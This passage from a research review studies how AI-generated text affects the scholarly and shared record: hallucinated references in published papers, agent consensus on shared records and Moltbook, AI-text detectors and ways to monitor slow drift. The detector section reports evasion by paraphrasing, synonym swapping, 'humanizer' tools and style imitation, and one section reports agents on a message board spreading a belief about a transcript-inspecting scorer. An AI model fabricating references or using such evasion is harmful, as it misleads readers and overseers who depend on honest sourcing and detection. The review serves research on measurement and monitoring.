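| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social science, law and humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025 is less exact than it looks. The data ended in August, and the researchers assumed the trend continued. Nearly two-thirds of the August total also came from PubMed Central, where they had checked only a sample.

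Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the figure as conservative, with good reason. They checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors passed. They also accepted any title that several papers in Google Scholar cited, even if Google Scholar had no record of the work itself. This rule avoids flagging obscure but genuine works, but it also misses nonexistent papers that many authors have already cited, so the audit probably undercounts laundered references in particular.

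Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also have raised the estimate. But the excess was larger in papers with stronger signs of AI writing, and in research fields where AI writing was more common, so language models are the most likely main cause. Most of the growth was in papers where at most a tenth of the references were unmatched. This suggests that many authors accept a few bad suggestions among good ones, and that a small number of wholly fabricated papers cannot explain the rise.

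The invented references also shifted credit towards well-known researchers. When the named authors matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. The real references in the same papers leaned towards prominent authors too. If a model also suggested many of those, they may account for more of the shift in credit than the invented ones, and checking that each reference exists would not reveal it.

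Existing checks caught only some hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not routinely audit reference lists. They also checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

### Smaller audits and a withdrawn figure

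Audits that check references by hand have found the same increase in several fields:

- Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, found no nonexistent references in the 2021 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences, but 38 in the 2025 proceedings, spread over 13 papers.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one.
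- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in computing education papers. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Checking flagged references by hand is essential, because software raises many false alarms. Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security through their own program, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen people then spent about a month checking these. More than half were genuine, and another fifth pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid: 603 could not be traced, and the rest had serious errors. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose to 1.61% in 2025, from an average of 0.89% over the previous five years. People were already making such errors before chatbots became common.

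In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. A reader's question prompted a second look, and İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The audit had relied on a program that extracted citations from PDF files, where spaces often disappear, so it joined genuine identifiers to the text that followed them, failed to find the result, and recorded a hallucination. The program also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

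The second audit took the reference lists from the authors' source files and checked doubtful entries individually. It found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that made up the original 17%. Nine were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing.

This should lower confidence in any high figure that comes straight from a program, but it weakens the 111-million-reference audit less. That audit subtracted a baseline, which removes tool errors that stay constant over time, while İlter's first audit had no baseline. The new 0.14% is also of the same order as the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. However, İlter found 11 of the 13 fabrications in two papers, while Zhao and colleagues found fabrications thinly spread. İlter's result is weaker evidence about the literature as a whole because it covers only 50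 papers on one subject.

The correction shows how laundering can happen even in research about laundering. A paper that cited İlter's January version would be citing a real document, but the figure in that version no longer has any support.

### How often models invent references

Tests of models find much higher rates of nonexistent references than audits of published papers do, because no author or editor catches the models' mistakes. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science. The share that did not exist ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's. The models did worst on recent work. About 28% of the references they dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025, a year from which the models had seen little or no text.

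*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic task. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply the missing reference without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. Among the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and about a fifth of the references it did give were fabricated.

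Models also got details wrong when they named a real paper. In responses with a real title and a working identifier, the author list was correct only about half the time. Usually the first author was right and the co-authors were invented. The fabrications in İlter's second audit also often mixed true and false details. İlter calls these "chimeric" references. Two of them carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm them.

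Agreement between models can help show that a cited work exists, provided the models make different mistakes. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models and found that when at least three of them cited the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time. Xu and colleagues repeated a request and found that real references recurred more consistently than invented ones. Both results depend on models rarely inventing the same paper. If several models learned the same false reference from published papers, their agreement would be another case of counting copies as independent evidence.

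### When a nonexistent paper gains citations

In December 2025, an academic journal received a manuscript that cited "Education governance and datafication", an article attributed to one of the journal's editors, Ben Williamson. The article did not exist. Williamson searched for the title and found it elsewhere with a second author, Nelli Piattoeva, and a different journal and year, but that version did not exist either (Williamson, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, 2026). He came across multiple citations of the nonexistent article, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

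Google Scholar collects references from inside papers, so an article that nobody wrote can have a citation count. According to Information Matters, a nonexistent article can show up in search results if several papers cite it. An author who searches for the title to check that the article exists may then find an entry that seems to confirm it.

Some of the authors citing this article may have got its title from a chatbot independently rather than copying it from one another. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* analysed this case and found that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Williamson and Piattoeva have written together, and Williamson writes about all three subjects in the title, so a model could plausibly invent the same article for many different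 people. The citation count would rise either way, but only copying would show that the published record had misled anyone.

One false reference now has a matching document online. Bienz and colleagues found a conference paper citing a work that did not exist at the place given. An unfinished text with that exact title and empty figures was on ResearchGate, a website where researchers upload papers. It was uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The researchers do not know who created it or why, but a search for the title now leads to something that looks like a source.

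The meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is better evidence that errors can pass from papers into models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to scans of two papers from the 1950s, in which software had joined words from neighbouring columns. It then appeared in papers by Iranian scientists in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, the phrase appeared in 22 papers on Google Scholar.

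Snoswell and colleagues asked several models to complete snippets of the original papers. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers concluded that the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a web archive.

This is good evidence that models learned an error from the written record, but weaker evidence that they then put it into new papers. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as language models spread, but mistranslation could also explain its use in some of those papers. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a chemist pointed out the phrase in November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released, and that a search then found several papers containing it, mostly with authors from Iran.

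### Do later systems reuse false references?

False references can reach later AI systems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* that developers train models on large collections of research papers, and that some AI research tools search such collections before they answer. Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of references to nonexistent publications that Google Scholar already listed as references in other papers. False references can stay in these collections for a long time. The Decoder describes an audit of biomedical papers with fabricated references in which publishers had not responded in 98.4% of cases. The rate of fabrication was 57% higher in review articles, which other authors and medical guidelines rely on heavily.

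However, the most direct test found that when models fabricated a reference, they usually made up a new one instead of repeating a published fabrication. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues gave the models had contained a fabricated reference when they were published. A model that had learned one of these fabrications might have repeated it when given the same passage. But the titles the models supplied had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

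This is evidence against reuse through training, but it is limited. Some of the tested models were released as early as March 2023 and could not have learned fabrications published later. A reference that appeared in only one paper would also be hard for a model to memorise. The models had no web search either, so the tests could not show whether an AI system would accept a false entry it found in Google Scholar or in another paper's reference list. False references can spread faster through search than through training, and may also spread more easily.

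According to Wang and colleagues, nobody has yet traced a particular AI-influenced paper as it enters a known collection, changes a named AI system, and alters a later paper or publishing decision through that system. İlter also treats the copying of false references into later work as an open question, and suggests using chimeric references as markers to study it. A particular combination of a wrong title, invented authors and a real identifier is unlikely to arise twice by chance, so finding it in a later paper would be good evidence of copying.

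## Do agents that share one record come to agree?

Agents that read one another's text often come to agree, sometimes within ten rounds of discussion. In experiments, the view they settle on tends to depend more on the underlying model's leaning than on their initial opinions. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents seem to have influenced one another much less, probably because most keep no lasting memory of what they read. Agreement among agents is also weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges, because agents built on similar models tend to make similar mistakes.

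### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people who can see earlier choices have good reason to ignore their own evidence. Hashemi and colleagues, who reran the Music Lab experiment with AI agents, trace the idea to two 1992 economics papers, one by Banerjee and one by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

Suppose agents decide in turn whether a dam opened in 1926 or 1962. Each has one private clue, which points to the right year 70% of the time. Each can see the years that earlier agents chose but not their clues. The first agent follows its clue. The second also follows its own, because if the two clues conflict, the evidence is tied. If both choose the same year, the third agent can infer that two clues point to it. The third agent's own clue cannot outweigh those two, so it chooses that year even if its clue points to the other, and so does every later agent.

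The first two clues are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two agents start afresh. The chance that the group settles on the wrong year is therefore:

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 15.5%

Adding more agents does not reduce this figure. On average, the group stops using new clues after three or four agents, even if thousands follow. By contrast, a majority vote of 25 agents who chose without seeing one another's choices would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

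A cascade is also easy to overturn, at least in theory. Later choices add no information to the first two, so an agent with three independent clues for the other year should go against everyone before it. But an agent that mistook each repeated choice for separate evidence would still follow the others. The problem disappears if agents record their clues as well as their choices, so a shared file that lists only conclusions is riskier than one that includes the evidence.

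Language-model agents give early choices a lot of weight. In Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, the first 30 agents' song recommendations usually predicted later recommendations better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. This was true for 12 of the 13 models when the titles were in random order and for all 13 when they were ordered by popularity. Among people, it was true only when the titles were ordered by popularity. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, mentioned the songs' popularity in every log.

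*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports an even stronger effect in chains of agents that assessed applications. Models with at least 70 billion weights agreed with the first decision more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an error. Copies of one model reading the same application might have agreed anyway, so this does not prove there was a cascade. The wording of the handover had a clearer effect. When one agent hedged its description of a risk, for example as "slightly elevated but acceptable", later agents often treated the hedge as a warning, and denials rose by 23% compared with a neutral description of the same data.

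Agents weigh earlier choices somewhat differently than the theory assumes. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents would share a post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. Agents almost never shared a post when 2 of their 10 contacts had shared it, but they shared far more often when 20 of 100 had. Copying may therefore start more easily in a large commons than in a small team, even when the same fraction of writers supports a claim.

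### Averaging opinions

Agents in a cascade each choose once, but agents that share a record may revise their views many times. In the DeGroot model, from 1974, an opinion is a number, and each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of that opinion and its neighbours'. If the network connects everyone, the agents normally all end up with the same opinion, an average of the starting opinions that gives more weight to better-connected agents.

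The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness, so each agent is also pulled back towards its own starting opinion. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, add a further pull towards one opinion that all the agents share, which they call a bias:

next opinion = weight × average + weight × own starting opinion + weight × shared bias

The three weights add up to 100%. Suppose one agent starts at −1 (strongly against a dam) and another at +1 (strongly in favour). When taking the average, each agent gives its own current opinion three times the weight of the other's. The shared bias is +0.6.

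| Model | Weight on average | Weight on starting opinion | Weight on shared bias | Final opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 100% | 0% | 0% | Both 0 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | 80% | 20% | 0% | −0.33 and +0.33 |
| Shared bias | 80% | 0% | 20% | Both +0.6 |

With a shared bias and no stubbornness, the starting opinions do not affect the end point, as in the iterated-learning chains. Agents that started at −1 and −0.5 would still end at +0.6, although neither favoured the dam at first. The other two models cannot produce this result because, as *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out, they keep every opinion within the range of the starting ones.

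### Which model fits AI agents?

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model closely matches how language-model agents change their views. They tested several model families in groups where every agent could read every other agent's messages and in groups where all messages went through one central agent. Opinions usually settled in fewer than ten rounds.

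Other experiments suggest that the pull comes mainly from the model's own leaning. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 20 agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent started for, against or neutral on a subject such as Bitcoin, veganism or remote work, then exchanged messages with its neighbours for 80 rounds.

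The DeGroot model predicted the speed of convergence well. The speed depends on a number between 0 and 1, written λ₂, that describes how slowly opinions mix across the network:

rounds needed to halve disagreement = ln 2 / (−ln λ₂)

Disagreement takes about 6.6 rounds to halve when λ₂ is 0.9, and one round when it is 0.5. Denser networks usually have a lower λ₂, so agents that read more of one another's text agree sooner.

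But the DeGroot model could not predict what the agents would agree on. It correctly predicted whether they would end up for, against or neutral 32% of the time, about the same as guessing. The agents tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, and some that began in favour of Bitcoin ended up against it. Agents agreed more closely when the prompt specified how much weight to give their own views. On a scale of 0 to 1, the final spread of opinion averaged 0.083 with that instruction and 0.165 without it.

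Probine and colleagues measured the influences on agents' opinions in groups of 30 discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, using the open-weight model families Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Adding a shared bias to the equation reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Adding stubbornness, meaning an agent's attachment to its starting opinion, made almost no difference. The fitted weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 4%, although the researchers reminded agents of it before every post. The weight on neighbours' opinions was less than 4% in Llama's groups but up to 17% in Qwen's.

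These results conflict less with those of Abedini and colleagues than they seem to. In their version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the fixed opinion that pulls an agent back can include what its language model learned in training. If every agent in a group runs on the same language model, that pull is hard to distinguish from a shared bias. Probine and colleagues also caution that their bias term may partly reflect the prompts or the program that scored the opinions.

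A shared record maintained mainly by copies of one model would therefore tend to drift towards that model's leaning, though the setting can change the outcome. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites experiments in which networks of agents reached a consensus that matched the science, but split into camps once researchers induced confirmation bias. It also cites an experiment in which agents that allocated funds kept more varied views when they formed opinions freely than when they chose from set options.

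### What happened on Moltbook

Those experiments gave agents a subject and made them respond to one another. Moltbook, which launched in late January 2026 as a discussion site much like Reddit, set no common task. Agents write posts in topic communities, comment on them and vote, while people can officially only watch.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. The average content of the posts soon stabilised, while individual posts remained varied. The stable average is weak evidence about whether agents influence one another, because the average of thousands of posts a day could stay the same even if no agent read any of them.

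The tests of individual agents are more informative. Li and colleagues checked whether agents moved towards the kinds of posts that had earned them the most votes, and found no more movement than when they shuffled the votes at random. After an agent commented on a post, its next 20 posts were no closer in meaning to that post than its previous 20. Agents did not move towards the site's average either. The researchers also asked agents, in 45 posts, to name influential users or notable posts, and only one of the 45 drew a reply with valid references.

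In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found more signs of social behaviour in data on 148,335 agents up to 28 February. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear shared pattern. In 130 communities (68.8%), at least one group did. Agents also defended these patterns. When repetitive posts for creating a digital token flooded the site, about a third of the 886 posts discussing them in unrelated communities were complaints.

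Feng and colleagues also compared agents' posts with their stated personas, the short descriptions in their profiles. For 9,214 agents, they measured how similar the posts were to the persona before and after the agent's most upvoted post. The similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256.

This is weak evidence that votes caused the change, because there was no control group without such a reward. In a separate test, similarity to personas also fell over agents' first week, from 0.509 to 0.476, whatever votes they received. The token posts, which made up 57% of all posts in the data, may also have contributed, because an agent that began to publish them after its most popular post would appear to abandon its persona.

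### How both findings can hold

An agent can move away from its persona without moving towards other agents. For example, if an agent that describes itself as a gardener starts writing about software, and one that describes itself as a programmer starts writing about philosophy, both have left their personas without copying each other. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that agents did not change in a common direction.

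Agents can also come to share patterns because they follow the same instructions, so changing one file can change many agents at once. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that fetched a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and followed it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) identified six changes to the site's instructions over 40 days. Rate limits and content filters changed agents' behaviour immediately, while advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. The paper also found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, so the patterns in *MoltNet* may lie more in the form of posts than in their subject.

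The dates also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, and the token flood peaked the next day, when 356,389 such posts made up 96% of everything published. Li and colleagues also removed any post that appeared unchanged more than 1,000 times. A measure of variety that included 9 February would probably have shown a sharp drop.

Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, offer an explanation that fits both studies. They examined how OpenClaw assembles each agent's input and concluded that posts depend mainly on the agent's identity file, its instructions and whatever else is in that input. An agent that has just read ten posts in one format may write an eleventh in the same format, but keep no trace of them the next day. *MoltNet* would detect the resemblance, while Li and colleagues' comparison of an agent's earlier and later posts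 would find no lasting influence. The site could still change over time, because other agents can read and reuse each new post.

### How much Moltbook can show

Reuters reported a security flaw which implied that Moltbook's operators did little or nothing to verify that agents ran the accounts. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) cite the report in *Let There Be Claws* and draw no conclusions about who wrote what. Feng and colleagues cite research by Ning Li that traced many of the site's viral episodes to people. According to Dube and colleagues, the same research found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments. A sudden trend on Moltbook could therefore be the work of a few people.

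Most accounts were also active too briefly to show slow change. In the first 12 days, the median time between an account's first and last visible action was 2.48 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussions they had started, and in *MoltNet*'s data nearly two-thirds of posts received no comments. Agents that write once and leave can add to the shared record, but there is no later writing to show whether reading it changed what they write.

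The lack of convergence on Moltbook shows that putting many agents on one site is not enough to make them agree. It is much weaker evidence about agents that have to consult a shared record, partly because the Moltbook agents had weak memory and posts rarely influenced them for long. A company's team of agents may read the same notes at the start of every task, which gives the notes a lasting influence.

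### Conventions and shared memory

Agreement can be useful even when no answer is more correct than another. If half a team's agents write dates with the day first, the others benefit from doing the same, and the benefit grows as more agents join. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of language-model agents developed shared conventions without being told to. The populations also developed collective biases, and a committed minority could shift everyone to a new norm.

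Evidence can't correct a convention the way it can correct a false date. This matters when the convention affects content, such as which customers count as "active" or which subjects deserve an article. Testing one agent may not reveal the problem, because interaction between agents can create, magnify or reverse biases, according to research cited in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*.

Agents that share a store can come to agree more without becoming more accurate, as in the shared-memory benchmark, or without seeing any new evidence, as in the experiment with posts about Bitcoin. Neither experiment tested the case where sharing should help most, in which each agent has correct information that the others lack.

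In *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), each agent saw a small part of a hidden national flag and had to name the country after exchanging views with the others. When agents talked in pairs, groups of 16 did best. Larger groups were less likely to agree on a wrong answer but more likely to split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one example, a group of 4 had too little evidence, a group of 16 correctly agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

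In another version, all the agents could see everyone's current answer, much like a shared record. The researchers varied only the instructions on how to use the other agents' reports. The average share of agents that finished with the right answer ranged from 54% to 81% depending on the instructions, so how agents interpret a record can matter as much as what is in it. In the paired version, the strongest encouragement to rely on others did not work best, because it could also amplify mistakes.

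### How many witnesses is a group worth?

Even agents that never communicate can make the same mistake, for example because they learned from the same web pages. Suppose several equally accurate agents each estimate the cost of a dam, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors. The average of n estimates is then as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

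| Correlation between errors | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3 between agents, going from 10 agents to 100 adds less than the evidence of one independent agent. Voting on questions with a right answer has a similar limit. If all the agents share a misconception on a tenth of the questions, a majority vote will get at least that tenth wrong, however many agents vote.

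Mixing models can help if their errors differ. In the flag experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate when they worked alone on the same pieces of flag. When wrong, GPT-4o tended to choose countries whose flags matched the visible piece, while GPT-5.4 more often chose countries whose flags did not. Among teams of eight agents that could all see one another's answers, the best included both models.

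Models from different companies can still lean the same way. Probine and colleagues found a fitted bias toward the "for" side in Llama, Qwen and Gemma on all three subjects, although its size varied. Some of this may come from the scoring program that all the tests used, and a shared leaning is not a mistake when the evidence supports it. Even so, models from three companies should not automatically count as three independent sources. Models from several developers also preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, which is another reason for caution.

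### A rumour on a message board

A shared record can also spread a false belief quickly. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents using a shared message board came to believe that an automated scorer would inspect transcripts of their work and disqualify some solutions, but no such check existed. Pavlova and Tanaka trace the belief to a few agents' reading of a research paper. Simon (2026) notes in *The Crowd in the Machine* that the agents who confirmed this untested claim repeated it without adding evidence.

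This was a rumour rather than slow drift, because it made one specific claim that investigators could trace to its source. A rumour on a temporary board may also disappear when the agents stop running, unless one of them copies it into a record that later agents use.

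## How can slow drift be detected?

Detecting slow drift requires comparing a collection with its own past and with the world over months or years. Programs that detect AI writing only check whether a model wrote a particular document, and the best ones now do this well for long English texts that a model wrote in full. Measures of whole collections also exist, but the usual alarms built on them react late to gradual change, and a baseline that moves with the data can hide the change completely. Most web monitoring tracks who wrote the pages rather than the claims in them.

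### How document detectors work

One kind of detector is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing. Emi and Spero trained the first version of Pangram this way (*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, 2024). They ran a preliminary network on a large pool of human text and collected the texts it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They then had language models write a counterpart to each one and retrained the network on both. Because the texts in a pair cover the same subject, the network has to learn differences in style.

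Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 has 6 bits. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) compared 200 human essays with 200 by GPT-4 Turbo and found that surprisal was lower and steadier in the AI essays.

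Low surprisal alone is weak evidence that text is AI-written, because people also write predictable text on routine subjects. Binoculars corrects for this by using two similar language models. It divides the text's average surprisal under one model by the average surprisal that the other model's predictions would have under the first model at the same points. If the second average is 4 bits for two passages on the same subject, a passage averaging 3 bits scores 0.75 and one averaging 4.2 bits scores 1.05. The passage with the lower score is more likely to be AI-written.

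General-purpose models can now do the same job from a simple prompt. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the study's 12 authors works for Pangram, but the result for Gemini does not depend on Pangram's product.

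### Where they fail

Error rates are much higher for other languages and for text that a person and a model produced together. The table shows the share of AI-written or AI-edited texts that two free detectors caught. The first three rows come from Visokay and colleagues and the last two from *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detection in scientific text. The studies used different test conditions, so only figures within a row are directly comparable.

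| Text | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English, fully AI-written | 72% | 73% |
| Other languages, fully AI-written | 36% | 15% |
| English, written jointly by a person and a model | 94% | 34% |
| Human text with minor AI polishing | 13% | 6% |
| Human text with major AI polishing | 65% | 18% |

Newer commercial versions do better. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the same non-English texts. It missed 36% of the texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of those the open version caught. Because their misses overlap, using two detectors from one company helps less than using two independent ones.

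Surprisal-based detectors pose a particular risk to people who write in English as a second language. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), two simple ones wrongly flagged more than 99% of academic texts by such writers as AI-generated. Pangram's own tests found no false positives in a small set of 91 essays by non-native writers (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.3*). But the company warns that lists, templates and dense equations are more likely to cause false positives, and lists and templates are common on web pages.

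AI text is also harder to detect when it is short. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human documents. When they cut texts to 50 words, the share of AI texts caught by Fast-DetectGPT, another surprisal-based detector, fell from 72% to 32%. The share caught by Binoculars stayed about the same. A trained classifier called RADAR caught more AI texts, but only because it now flagged 61% of the human texts as well.

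One pass through a paraphrasing program lowered Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 68%, while replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms lowered it to 30%. Shill and Nandi cite a tool built to evade detection that left detectors catching an average of 0.1% of AI texts. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, Pangram reports that the fourth version of its detector catches 98.83% of texts from 13 common "humanizer" tools.

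Light editing and ordinary style instructions matter more than deliberate evasion in slow drift, because nobody is trying to avoid detection. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial AI-text detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed at most 1% of AI text written from a basic prompt. When the model first read five passages by an author and imitated the style, they missed 10% to 18% of its text, and about a quarter or more of its scientific writing.

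Counting a detector's uncertain results as AI can catch more edited text, but it also raises more false alarms. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), counting GPTZero's "mixed" and low-confidence results as AI increased its false-positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT about tenfold.

### Why authorship does not reveal drift

A perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a document is wrong. In the retrieval experiment by Yu and colleagues, the AI-written pages contained the correct answer more often than the originals did. Many of the copied misprints in physics papers, meanwhile, came from people. In a shared memory that only agents write, the detector would label every entry as AI-written every week, however much the content changed.

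A human writer can also carry a model's ideas onto a page. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. A count of AI-written prose would miss all of these stories, but frontier models recognised the ideas as AI-generated in between 30% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 98% (Claude Fable 5.2) of them.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) extends the objection by considering what a reader would learn about a text's reasoning if every sentence were labelled correctly. In its small trials, identical sentences sometimes received different labels when the surrounding text changed.

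### Measuring a whole collection

Pairwise similarity, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of documents, is the most direct measure of variety. A rise suggests that variety is falling. But it also rises when a big news event leads many writers to cover the same subject, and it barely changes when a fact such as a date is altered. Comparing only documents on the same subject removes the effect of news events but doesn't help detect altered facts.

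Another measure averages all the embeddings from one day and compares that average with another day's. On Moltbook, Li and colleagues found that this average soon stabilised, but much of that is arithmetic. If posts on both days come from the same mix of subjects, with average pairwise similarity s and N posts a day, then:

similarity of the two averages ≈ s / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With s = 0.05, this gives 0.84 for 100 posts a day and 0.998 for 10,000. A site that grows quickly will therefore seem to settle down even if its content does not change. Averages also hide changes that cancel out.

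The number of distinct answers to a question is easier to interpret, but it ignores how common each answer is. Suppose 100 pages give ten answers, with ten pages for each. Later, 91 pages give one answer and the other nine answers appear on one page each. The count is still ten. A better measure is the effective number of answers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It falls from 10 to 1.2. A small sample can miss rare answers, which affects both measures. A fall can also be an improvement if the question has a correct answer and writers have found it.

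The most useful tool for detecting factual drift is a fixed panel of questions that a monitor puts to the collection at regular intervals. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned from one another and tracked them with a panel of 50 questions, ten of which had answers that changed with the environment. Agents that never replaced a stored answer stayed nearly perfect on the 40 questions with fixed answers but fell to about 20% on the other ten, no better than chance. A panel with only fixed-answer questions would not have detected this decline.

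A panel covers only the questions somebody thought to include. If those questions become public, writers may improve the answers to them and neglect the rest.

### A frozen archive as a control

The measuring tool can change as well as the collection. The developers of Pangram, a detector of AI text, released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026 and a correction five days later that could change up to 3% of its predictions. If all those changes went in the same direction, they would equal about four months of growth in AI text at the rate Visokay and colleagues estimated. Web pages have also become longer since 2019, and detectors work better on long pages, so the flagged share would rise a little even if AI use stayed the same.

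A frozen archive helps to separate drift in the collection from changes in the model that reads and scores the answers. The monitor runs each test on the live collection and on a dated copy that nobody can edit. Suppose the share of favourable answers about a dam rises from 62% to 70% in the live collection and from 62% to 67% in the frozen copy. The frozen text cannot have changed, so 5 of the 8 points come from the model, and about 3 come from the collection.

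The pre-2022 web snapshots that Visokay and colleagues used are a control of this kind. Such a control is weaker for new subjects and formats, because the old archive contains no examples of them.

### Why ordinary alarms miss slow change

A standard control chart, which factories have used for about a century, raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its normal average. This works well for sudden faults but can be slow to detect gradual drift. If a measure of a collection drifts by 0.02 standard deviations a week, its mean takes 150 weeks, nearly three years, to reach the alarm line.

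A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead of judging each week alone. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each week the test takes the standardised measurement, subtracts an allowance for harmless variation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + measurement − allowance)

The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold. With an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 5, and ignoring random noise, the drifting measure produces these totals:

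| Week | Mean of the measure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 3.24 |
| 35 | 0.70 | 5.29 (alarm) |

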